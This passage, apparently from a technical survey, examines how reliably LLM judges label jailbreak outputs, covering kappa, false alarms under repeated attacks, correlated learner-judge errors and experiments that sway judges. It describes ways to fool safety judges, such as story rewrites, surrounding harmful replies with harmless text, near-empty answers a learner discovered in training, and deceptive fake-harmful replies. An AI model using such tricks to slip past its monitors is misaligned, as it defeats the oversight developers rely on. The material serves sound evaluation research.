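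The eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, passing 918 and flagging 10, and disagreed on the other 112. HarmBench's classifier matched the human label on 97% of all replies. Most of its 27 errors were among the 112 disputed replies, where its accuracy was between 77% and 82%, based on the published counts.

The 97% is misleading too, because a judge that passed all 1,040 replies would have been right 95% of the time. Many audits therefore report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

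$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both labellers assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually did. A judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. HarmBench's classifier has a kappa of about 0.65 and missed 21 of the 48 successful attacks.

A high agreement rate can mean almost nothing when one label dominates. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges whether replies to requests for advice, such as financial advice, were refusals. The judge Command-A gave the same answer across six languages 99.9% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was 0.00 because it hardly ever used one of the two labels.

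Results for Llama Guard also depend on the sample. In Wan and colleagues' study, Llama Guard 3 was right 98% of the time, missing 3 of the 48 successes and raising 20 false alarms. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that Llama Guard matched the human consensus on 95% of 97 replies, with a kappa of 0.90. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges disagreed. On the 132 that people could label clearly, a Llama Guard model was right 77% of the time and GPT-4o 78%.

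The comparison with a coin flip is therefore too strong for judges in general, but it may be about right for flagged replies, which matter most in a training loop because only they enter the training data as failures. If developers use a second judge to check the first one's flags, it will face the same kind of sample as the four judges in the audit.

The audit also contains an error that affects its estimate of the StrongREJECT judge's false-alarm rate. It reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but those counts give 22% and 78%. The ICML 2026 version's abstract gives only the total. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer replies at each higher level of harm. If so, nearly four in five of the judge's flags in this sample were false alarms.

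### Newer judges

None of the four judges in the audit is a frontier model from 2026. Smaller checks of newer judges mostly give better results, though on different material. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. The model's kappa with one human labeller was 0.86 on whether a reply gave usable harmful content. In *ScopeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 labelled 200 replies about cultural norms as appropriate, evasive or harmful, and its kappa with the agreed human labels was 0.72.

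Agreement between people is a rough standard for these numbers. The two people in *ScopeBench* had a kappa of 0.78 with each other, and GPT-5.5's kappa was close to that. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently labeled 1,200 replies to jailbreaks as refusals or not, and their kappa was only 0.65. They settled their disagreements by discussion before comparing the labels with the judge's. A judge can't be expected to match any one person perfectly if people disagree this often about whether a reply is a refusal.

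The audit's claim that a judge's accuracy depends on the learner has held up better. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, compared GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with human labels on replies from five learners. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74 for a Gemini 2.5 model, 0.54 for GPT-4.1-mini itself, 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B and about zero for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. A judge that agrees with humans on one learner's replies may therefore not agree with them on another's. Training also changes the learner, so developers running a loop probably need to recheck the judge against human labels after a few rounds.

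### False alarms under repeated attempts

Even a judge that rarely flags harmless replies is likely to report a false success if an attack makes enough attempts, as in Best-of-N. Each cell in the table shows the chance that the judge flags at least one reply in a given number of independent attempts against a learner that never gives a harmful reply.

| False-alarm rate | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
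|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0005% | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

To keep the risk of a false success below 5% over 10,000 attempts, the judge must wrongly flag no more than about five in a million harmless replies. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 human-labelled harmless replies without one false alarm, by the same calculation as for an empty search. In Wan and colleagues' sample, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 20 of 992 harmless replies. At that rate, the chance of at least one false success reaches 87% after 100 independent attempts.

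In practice, a judge's errors aren't independent, which can help or hurt. If the learner gives the same refusal 10,000 times, a judge that repeats its errors on identical replies has only one chance to be wrong. Best-of-N changes characters in each input, which tends to vary the replies and gives the judge more chances to err.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate against the smallest Gemma model, but the lowest after the auditors multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that the learner produced at least one harmful reply is 22% with one flagged reply, 70% with five and 91% with ten.

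This remedy works only for requests on which the learner sometimes fails. If the learner always refuses properly, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will still wrongly flag about ten of 10,000 replies. The calculation would then give a 91% chance of a failure that never happened. Having a person read the ten flagged replies would be safer. For 100 requests that is about 1,000 replies, fewer than the auditors themselves labelled.

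The auditors also found that people didn't rate replies from later stages of an attack's optimisation as more harmful than those from earlier stages. They suggest that attacks mostly work by stopping the learner from refusing, and don't make its answers more harmful after that. They acknowledge that the screening could have produced part of this pattern, because it had already removed most of the early refusals.

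### Answers that look harmful but are useless

A learner can comply with a forbidden request without giving the user anything that works. Gao recounts that StrongREJECT's developers found many supposedly successful jailbreaks to be "empty", with no refusal but little real content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a more troubling case from *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, a second 2025 paper by Panfilov and other researchers. Some models answered harmful requests with deceptive text that only sounded harmful, and safety classifiers counted it as a successful attack.

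Even after correction against human labels, the success rates in *A Coin Flip for Safety* may overstate how much real help an attacker would get. The labellers rated whether the learner was trying to comply, so they counted malicious code as harmful even if it would never run.

Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance with the request from harmful consequences and use both in their labelling rule. For weapons or hacking, a reply that gives steps counts as harmful even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, a reply counts as harmful only if it could cause harm. When Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged it for violence. HarmBench's classifier and the GPT-4o judge with the clearest criteria treated it as parody and did not flag it.

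Researchers often leave the definition of harm to the judge. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 5 developed their own definition, 23 gave none, and most of the others took one from earlier work or relied on the evaluator's.

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant invents "1234 Main Street" when a fraudster asks for Maria Keller's address. The reply reveals nothing about her, but it may send the fraudster to someone else's home. The shop has to decide whether such a reply is forbidden before anyone can say whether the judge was right. If the shop forbids only real addresses, the judge also needs to see the order record. Human labellers can also lack the information they need. Wan and colleagues note that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about a country they don't know.

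### Agreement within panels of judges

Developers sometimes use several judges and take the majority label. As with repeated answers from one judge, this works well only if the errors are independent. If they are, and three judges each err 10% of the time, the majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether judges' errors are independent. The auditors measured how often each judge was right on the replies that all the other judges had labelled wrongly. If the errors were independent, each judge's accuracy would have stayed the same, but one judge's fell from 54% to 17%, and others fell from 59% to 30% and from 51% to 23%. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear relationship with the human ratings either.

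Some of this overlap may come from wrong human labels, because all the judges will appear to fail on a reply that a person mislabelled. The screen also selected harmless replies that look harmful. Even so, the drop to 17% is large and suggests that a panel of these judges would correct few of its members' mistakes. The auditors compiled 971 replies on which at most one judge was right as a test for future judges. They also selected the 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Part of that gain probably comes from choosing the requests by the same scores used to measure it.

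*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) gives a more favourable result. The majority label of three open models matched human labels about 94% of the time, on samples of 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies in each language. It's unclear how much combining the models' labels helped, since one of the three might have done as well alone.

Agreement between judges is also a poor substitute for human labels. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) compared GPT-5 with people and with two other judges on safety questions involving images. GPT-5's kappa was 0.68 with people, 0.82 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.83 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper treats these figures as converging evidence that GPT-5 is reliable. But GPT-5 could agree more with the other models than with people because all three models share errors that people don't make, although noise in the human labels could also have lowered its agreement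 with people.

Running the same judge again provides even less information. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a Claude Opus judge's chance-corrected agreement was 0.96 with itself and 0.73 with a GPT judge. A judge this consistent will also repeat most of its errors. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had a model grade students' science answers ten times each. Accuracy rose from 77% to 81% when they kept only the answers on which the ten runs almost completely agreed, so nearly one in five of those grades was still wrong.

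Frontier judges can disagree considerably on finer scales. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score 112 replies from 1 (hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Depending on the pair, two judges gave the same score 41% to 60% of the time. Most scores were 1 or 2, so random scoring would produce a match nearly 40% of the time if all three judges used the scores in the same overall proportions. But the judges mostly disagreed about whether a refusal was hard or soft, and all three recognised each of the four successful attacks. The study had no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

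### Correcting a reported rate

If developers know a judge's error rates, they can estimate the true rate of forbidden outputs from the rate it reports. Let $f$ be the share of outputs that the judge flags, $\theta$ the share that are actually forbidden, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The flagged outputs consist of correct flags and false alarms:

$$f = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-c) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{f-(1-c)}{s+c-1}$$

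Suppose the judge flags 30% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The true rate is $(0.30-0.20)/0.70$, or about 14%, and the judge's precision is 43%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the flagged rate by multiplying it by the precision, as Gao also recommends, which here gives about 13%. The result always equals the true rate times the sensitivity, so it is too low by exactly the share of outputs that the judge wrongly leaves unflagged. The difference is small when the sensitivity is 0.9. One of Gao's prompted judges had a precision of 94% but a sensitivity of 17%, and for that judge the corrected rate would be less than a fifth of the true one.

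The full formula needs error rates measured on the same kind of outputs as those being judged. HarmBench's classifier flagged 3.2% of the replies in Wan and colleagues' study. With the sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 84% measured on HarmBench's own outputs, the formula gives an impossible true rate of minus 16%. On Wan and colleagues' replies, the classifier's sensitivity was 56% and its specificity was 99%.

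A judge's error rates can also differ between two learners in the same study, which changes their ranking. GCG's success rate was 4.2% against Llama-2 and 5.0% against Llama-3 according to the human labels, a difference that could easily be chance. HarmBench's classifier reported 4.4% against Llama-2 but only 1.9% against Llama-3, where it missed 16 of the 26 successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation classifier reported 3.5% and 7.7%. It wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's replies, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Applying the same correction to both learners would not have fixed either classifier's comparison.

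Published error rates also sometimes use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a judge on 270 replies and reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6%. This is the number of missed violations divided by all 270 replies, though the paper explains it as the judge missing one in ten violations. The other figures imply about 195 violations, of which the judge missed 26, or 13%. The reported false-alarm rate of 3.7% similarly becomes about 13% when the false alarms are divided by the harmless replies alone, so putting the published rates into the formula would give the wrong answer.

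Developers can avoid borrowed error rates by having people label a small random sample of the outputs they want to measure. Suppose the judge has flagged 30% of a large collection, and people label 400 outputs from it. They find 51 forbidden outputs among 120 flagged ones and 6 among 280 that the judge passed. The estimate is

$$0.30 \times \frac{51}{120} + 0.70 \times \frac{6}{280} \approx 14\%$$

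with a 95% margin of about 2.9 percentage points. Without the judge, the same 400 labels would give a margin of 3.4 points, and people would have to label about 560 outputs to do as well. The sample removes the judge's bias, and the judge's verdicts on the rest of the collection save some human work.

This saving has a limit. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the example, the learner stays out of the forbidden set about 86% of the time and the judge is right about 81% of the time, so the limit applies. As safety training makes the learner leak less, the judge must be more accurate to avoid the limit. Once the learner leaks in only 1% of its replies, the judge has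 to be right more than 99% of the time.

The limit applies to random samples, and developers can do somewhat better by choosing which outputs people read. With 200 flagged and 200 passed outputs, the margin in the example falls to about 2.5 points, while a random sample would need about 760 labels to match that. If people read only the flagged outputs, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the estimate stops at about 13%.

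## Experiments that alter an output's surface to sway the judge

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong, but rarely why. In Wan and colleagues' study, most of the replies that HarmBench's classifier missed were fake news and fake reviews. These differed from the replies it caught in topic, tone and length, so it is unclear from the audit which difference mattered. Researchers can test this by changing one feature that has no bearing on whether a reply is forbidden, keeping the content the same, and running the judge again. If verdicts change more often than the judge's ordinary inconsistency would explain, the altered feature is the cause.

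Suppose the furniture shop's assistant replies, "Maria Keller lives at 14 Alder Row." An experimenter adds "I'm sorry, I can't share customer details" to the start of the reply. The edited reply still leaks the address, so a judge that flags only the original has reacted to the apology.

### Measuring the effect of one change

The usual measure is the *flip rate*. If $y_i'$ is the altered version of reply $y_i$, then over $N$ replies

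$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[J(x_i, y_i') \neq J(x_i, y_i)\big]$$

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each judge's verdict with its own verdict on the clean text, because judges already lean in different directions. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that change, measures stability but doesn't measure accuracy, so the direction of the flips matters too. Suppose a judge reviews 100 leaks, and adding an apology makes it pass 20 that it had flagged and flag 5 that it had passed. The flip rate is 25%, and the miss rate rises by 15 percentage points.

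Some verdicts change even when the output is unaltered. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, reran 11 judges on unchanged inputs with random sampling switched off. GPT-4 Turbo still changed 5.7% of its verdicts, so if 6% of its verdicts flipped after an alteration, that would not be evidence of bias.

The alteration also must not change which label is correct. Of the seven alterations in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), four only add a note before or after the answer. Two others reword the answer, so the researchers had six graduate students compare 500 reworded answers with the originals to check that the quality hadn't dropped.

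### Apologies and the order of replies

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had language models judge pairs of replies to 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In one test, each pair was a reply and the same reply with an apology in front. The judge had to pick the safer one or declare a tie, which was the right answer. The score was the share of pairs in which the judge picked the apologetic copy, minus the share in which it picked the original. GPT-4 Turbo scored up to 98% and GPT-4o 83%. Command R Plus scored close to zero, and the smaller Command R favored the version without the apology by 49 points.

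Because the two replies were otherwise identical, the 98% could come from a judge that uses the apology to break ties but never lets it outweigh real harm. In a second test, closer to practice, the judge compared replies from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's replies. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. The order of the replies had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the second reply, while Llama 3 70B favoured the first by 18 points. Adding a fake source lowered the win rate by up to 8 points. A wordier version, or a closing offer of further help, changed it by about 2 points at most.

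These judges date from 2024, but the result is relevant to how developers check any judge. The larger models generally agreed with people more often than the smaller ones, but they weren't consistently harder to sway. A judge can therefore score well in an audit against human labels and still be misled by an apology, especially if most of the safe replies in the audit happen to contain one.

### Stories, formatting and length

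A judge that labels one reply at a time has no order to be biased about, but style can still sway it. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet-point list, a news report and a story. They then collected new human labels for the rewritten replies, which matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The story versions changed the judges' error rates most:

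| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, as a story | False alarms, original | False alarms, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

For the first three judges, misses rose and false alarms fell, which suggests that they became more likely to pass any reply told as a story. Llama Guard moved slightly the other way. Each percentage is based on 50 replies, so WildGuard's increase in misses amounts to five replies and Llama Guard's increase in false alarms to three. Bullet points made little difference to any judge, while the news style doubled the misses of HarmBench's classifier.

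Eiras and colleagues also tested text meant to mislead the judge. When they surrounded each reply with harmless text, WildGuard classified all 50 harmful replies as harmless. HarmBench's classifier withstood this, but a much longer harmless passage added only at the end raised its miss rate to 94%.

Formatting is harder to study because people may also have good reason to prefer a well-formatted answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) therefore compares judges with people. Two annotators preferred the version with headings, lists and similar markup 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The bias is the judges' difference from the human figure rather than from 50%. The human figure comes from only 30 pairs and has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the gap between people and the least biased of these four judges could be due to chance.

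Length raises a similar problem because a longer answer often contains more information. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant made answers wordier without changing their meaning, which mostly had no effect on the judges' verdicts or made them slightly less favorable. *Judging the Judges* used a model to expand answers and warns that the result may partly reflect the quality of the filler.

Even studies that measure several effects together can fail to separate them. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures the effects of formatting, order and answer labels (A and B, or 1 and 2) on the same three judges. Its formatting test shows a plain answer and the same answer with a bullet in front, always in the same order, so a judge that prefers one position would seem to prefer one format. The paper also notes that the score depends on the length of the answer after the bullet.

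### The judge's instructions and the choice of model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested whether a judge's prompt template affects how easily an attacker can sway the judge. The judge assesses quality, not safety, on tasks such as translation and coding. The attacker submits a poor answer with added text meant to influence the judge, and succeeds if the judge prefers it to a good reference answer. The table shows one attack's success rates on translation with three published templates.

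| Judge | Plain template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% |

No template was safest for every judge, so developers who change the judge model have to test the template again. Li and colleagues built their own template by swapping parts one at a time and keeping whatever made OpenChat-3.5 harder to sway. Against Mistral-7B, three attacks had an average success rate of 17.5% with this template and at least 40% with the others. They report that their template consistently beats existing ones, but Arena-Hard's did better on OpenChat-3.5, where the attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, compared with 6.1% for theirs.

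The choice of model also mattered, though no type of model was reliably robust. When judges scored single answers, the attacks' average success rate ranged from 62% against JudgeLM-13B, a model trained for judging, to 92% against gpt-oss-120b, with GPT-5 at 83%. These rates overstate how often an attack would change a decision. Any rise in the score relative to the answer's measured quality counts as a success, so an attack that makes the answer worse can count even when the score stays the same. GPT-5's average shift was about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

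Attacks worked best on tasks with the loosest standards for judging an answer. When judges compared two answers, the average attack success rate was 74% for summaries of code and about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual questions.

### Near-empty answers

However, clear criteria don't always protect a judge. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct reference answer and an almost empty response, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. They noticed the problem when a learner in training began to produce such responses. Across ten of these responses and five sets of questions, many of them mathematical, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% as correct, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and o1 6%. These errors are misses, though the paper calls them false positives.

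Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost perfectly on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.88. A sample of ordinary answers contains few blank ones, so the audit couldn't have exposed the weakness.

Deng and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they used the same Qwen model to grade science answers. It rejected more than 90% of answers such as "solution" or "I don't know". The rubric in their prompt had separate labels for irrelevant and off-topic answers, which may have helped, though the questions differed too. When the judge did accept such an answer, it sometimes ignored the bare word and reconstructed a correct justification from the reference answer. Another of Zhao and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 88% of near-empty answers to grade-school mathematics questions, but none when they removed the question from the prompt.

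An empty reply leaks nothing, so a judge that checks only for violations should pass it. The weakness matters when developers also use a judge to check that the learner still does its job, because the shop's assistant could then pass both checks by saying almost nothing.

### Unclear rules

A judge may also change its verdict because the rule doesn't settle the case. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All twelve defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The judge applied each version to six models' replies to HarmBench's 400 requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and versions that differed only in wording gave rates up to 20.1 percentage points apart.

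Most of this variation came from copyright requests, whose harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Weighted by the number of requests, copyright accounts for roughly four fifths of the movement. The problem seems to be in the rule, since a definition based on actionable information works for bomb-making instructions but doesn't settle whether a close paraphrase of a novel is harmful. The rate for harassment didn't move, but only because the judge flagged nothing in that category under any version.

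The judge's average kappa with itself across the twelve versions was 0.62. When Zhang divided the versions among three judge models, it fell to 0.47. The second figure is probably the closest thing to a measure of how much judges disagree when applying the same written rule, but it also reflects differences in wording, because the models received different versions. Zhang had no human labels and concludes that benchmarks are under-specified, not necessarily inaccurate.

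Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, studied judges that ignore a clear rule by giving 13 judges altered safety policies. One policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a neutral request for support resources. On a multilingual set of prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed about 5%. The judges mainly labelled users' requests, though the results for models' replies were similar.

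To check whether the judges had misunderstood the definitions, Alloula and colleagues kept them but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2". The judges then followed changes to the rules more than twice as well. Most also made no errors when applying a rule that prohibited only ball sports. They could evidently understand new rules, but applied their own idea of what is unsafe when a rule conflicted with it.

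When judges disagree, either the rule or a judge may be at fault. Suppose a shop's rule forbids revealing a customer's address, and judges disagree about a reply that mentions "the blue house opposite the post office". If the managers who wrote the rule disagree too, the rule is unclear, and there is no correct label to compare the judges with. Suppose the managers then decide that the reply is forbidden and extend the rule to "any description that would let a stranger find the home". Judges that had been guessing should now flag the reply, and a judge that still passes it isn't following the rule. Judges can also agree when a rule is unclear, since those with similar training may all fill a gap in the same way.

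### Remedies and what they leave

Each remedy deals with a particular failure.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Measured or calculated effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised order | Preference for a position | Neither reply gains on average | More random errors in the labels |
| Written definition of harm | Judge's own standard | Accuracy changed by about 2 points at most (Alloula and colleagues) | Judges resist definitions that differ from their training |
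| Reasoning first, then a vote over five answers | Near-empty answers accepted | 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B, but 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B (Zhao and colleagues) | Most of the problem, and a worse one for the smaller judge |
| Training on truncated answers | Near-empty answers accepted | 1.1% to 0.1% (Zhao and colleagues) | Other surface changes |
| Panel with opposing biases | Apology and order effects | Much smaller shifts than for single judges (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant) | Some sensitivity to both |
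| Warning in the judge's prompt | Text meant to sway the judge | No gain: 60% to 62% (Li and colleagues) | The whole problem |
| Second model that screens inputs | Text meant to sway the judge | 60% to 27% (Li and colleagues) | Rejects a third of honest answers |

Randomising the order of the replies stops a judge's position bias from favouring either model, but the bias still adds random errors to the labels. Suppose a judge picks the second reply in 30% of pairs regardless of content, and identifies the safer reply in 90% of the rest. It is right in 93% of pairs if the safer reply always comes second, 63% if it always comes first, and 78% if the order is random, which leaves 22% of the labels wrong.

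Reasoning before the verdict backfired most on grade-school mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B accepted 88% of near-empty answers when it reasoned first, up from 13% when it did not. A judge that works through the problem may reach the right answer itself and then give the response credit for it.

Ordinary grading examples produced most of the improvement in what looks like the most successful remedy, training judges on altered examples. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 truncated answers, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The ordinary examples alone had cut the 7-billion-parameter model's acceptance of near-empty answers from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated ones mainly helped with the worst cases, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%, and agreement with people stayed high. Such training may protect only against the alterations it includes. HarmBench's developers had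 tested their classifier against some deliberate changes, yet in Eiras and colleagues' experiment its miss rate rose more than any other judge's when replies were rewritten as stories.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose their panel partly because its members had shown opposite biases on the same data used to test the panel, so the gain may be smaller on new replies.

More detailed rubrics have a drawback too. When Deng and colleagues moved from two labels to five, the judge's accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and its kappa from 0.51 to 0.34. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions instead, such as whether a reply contains misinformation, but they didn't test this. Developers could also choose judges that follow unfamiliar policies more readily, but Alloula and colleagues warn that such judges may be easier to mislead with false information.

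## Measurements of shared errors between learner and judge

A training loop depends on how often the judge misses the violations its own learner commits, but audits usually report the judge's average miss rate. The two rates can differ widely if the learner and judge tend to fail on the same inputs.

### Why correlation can matter more than accuracy

Suppose the furniture shop's developers have a large set of attack inputs, and the learner leaks an address on a share $p$ of them. On a share $q$ of the inputs, the judge would miss a leak if the learner produced one. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between these two failures across inputs. Both models then fail on the same input with probability

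$$P(\text{both fail}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

The term $pq$ is the overlap expected if the failures are independent. The rest follows from the definition of correlation, which is the overlap beyond chance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

The table uses illustrative numbers, with a learner that leaks on 2% of the inputs.

| Judge's average miss rate | Correlation | Both fail | Share of this learner's leaks that the judge misses |
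|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.5% | 73% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.0% | 51% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.4% | 20% |

With a correlation of 0.3, a judge that catches 90% of leaks on average catches only 27% of this learner's leaks. If its average miss rate were halved, it would still miss half of them. A judge that misses 20% of leaks on average, but whose errors are unrelated to the learner's, would let through about a quarter as many of this learner's leaks as the first judge. The correlation between the first judge and the learner can't exceed 0.43, because the two models can't fail together more often than the learner fails. At that limit, the first judge misses all of this learner's leaks.

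### Error consistency and CAPA

Shared errors are easy to overlook in accurate models, which agree on most items simply because both are right. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced a measure called *error consistency* that corrects for this, to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be

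$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. Error consistency is then

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models with 90% accuracy agree by chance on 82% of items (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they agree on 91%, then $k = (0.91 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.5$. This rise in agreement from 82% to 91% means that both models are wrong on 5.5% of items instead of 1%. When the two accuracies are equal, as here, $k$ equals the correlation $\rho$.

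Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted the measure to multiple-choice questions. Their version, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* or CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities for option $o$, the observed agreement over a set of questions $D$ is

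$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The agreement expected by chance is

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

where $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give the correct option. CAPA puts these two quantities into the same formula as $k$.

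Suppose the two 90% models answer four-option questions with complete confidence. Their CAPA is 0.52 if they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, and 0.32 if they do so only a third of the time. With only two labels, such as forbidden and allowed, each question has one wrong answer, so CAPA for fully confident models equals error consistency.

### Evidence from questions with known answers

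Most measurements of shared errors use factual questions, because researchers can look up the correct answers. Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, the same test that Panfilov and colleagues used to measure attackers' capability. Each model answered every question once by choosing an option and once in its own words. Nine judges marked the answers in the models' own words right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

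Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between a model's average mark and its CAPA with the judge averaged 0.84. Part of this reflects real quality, since accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%.

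Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They used published answers from two leaderboards and fitted a regression to see which features of a model pair predict this agreement.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
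| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Increase if both come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On Helm, high accuracy predicted shared wrong answers much better than a shared developer did. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Random guessing is a weak baseline for comparison because almost anyone might choose some of the wrong options. These percentages also can't serve as $\rho$ in the joint-failure formula, because they measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and the formula requires how often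 both are wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. In some cases the overstatement was much larger for models from the judge's own provider.

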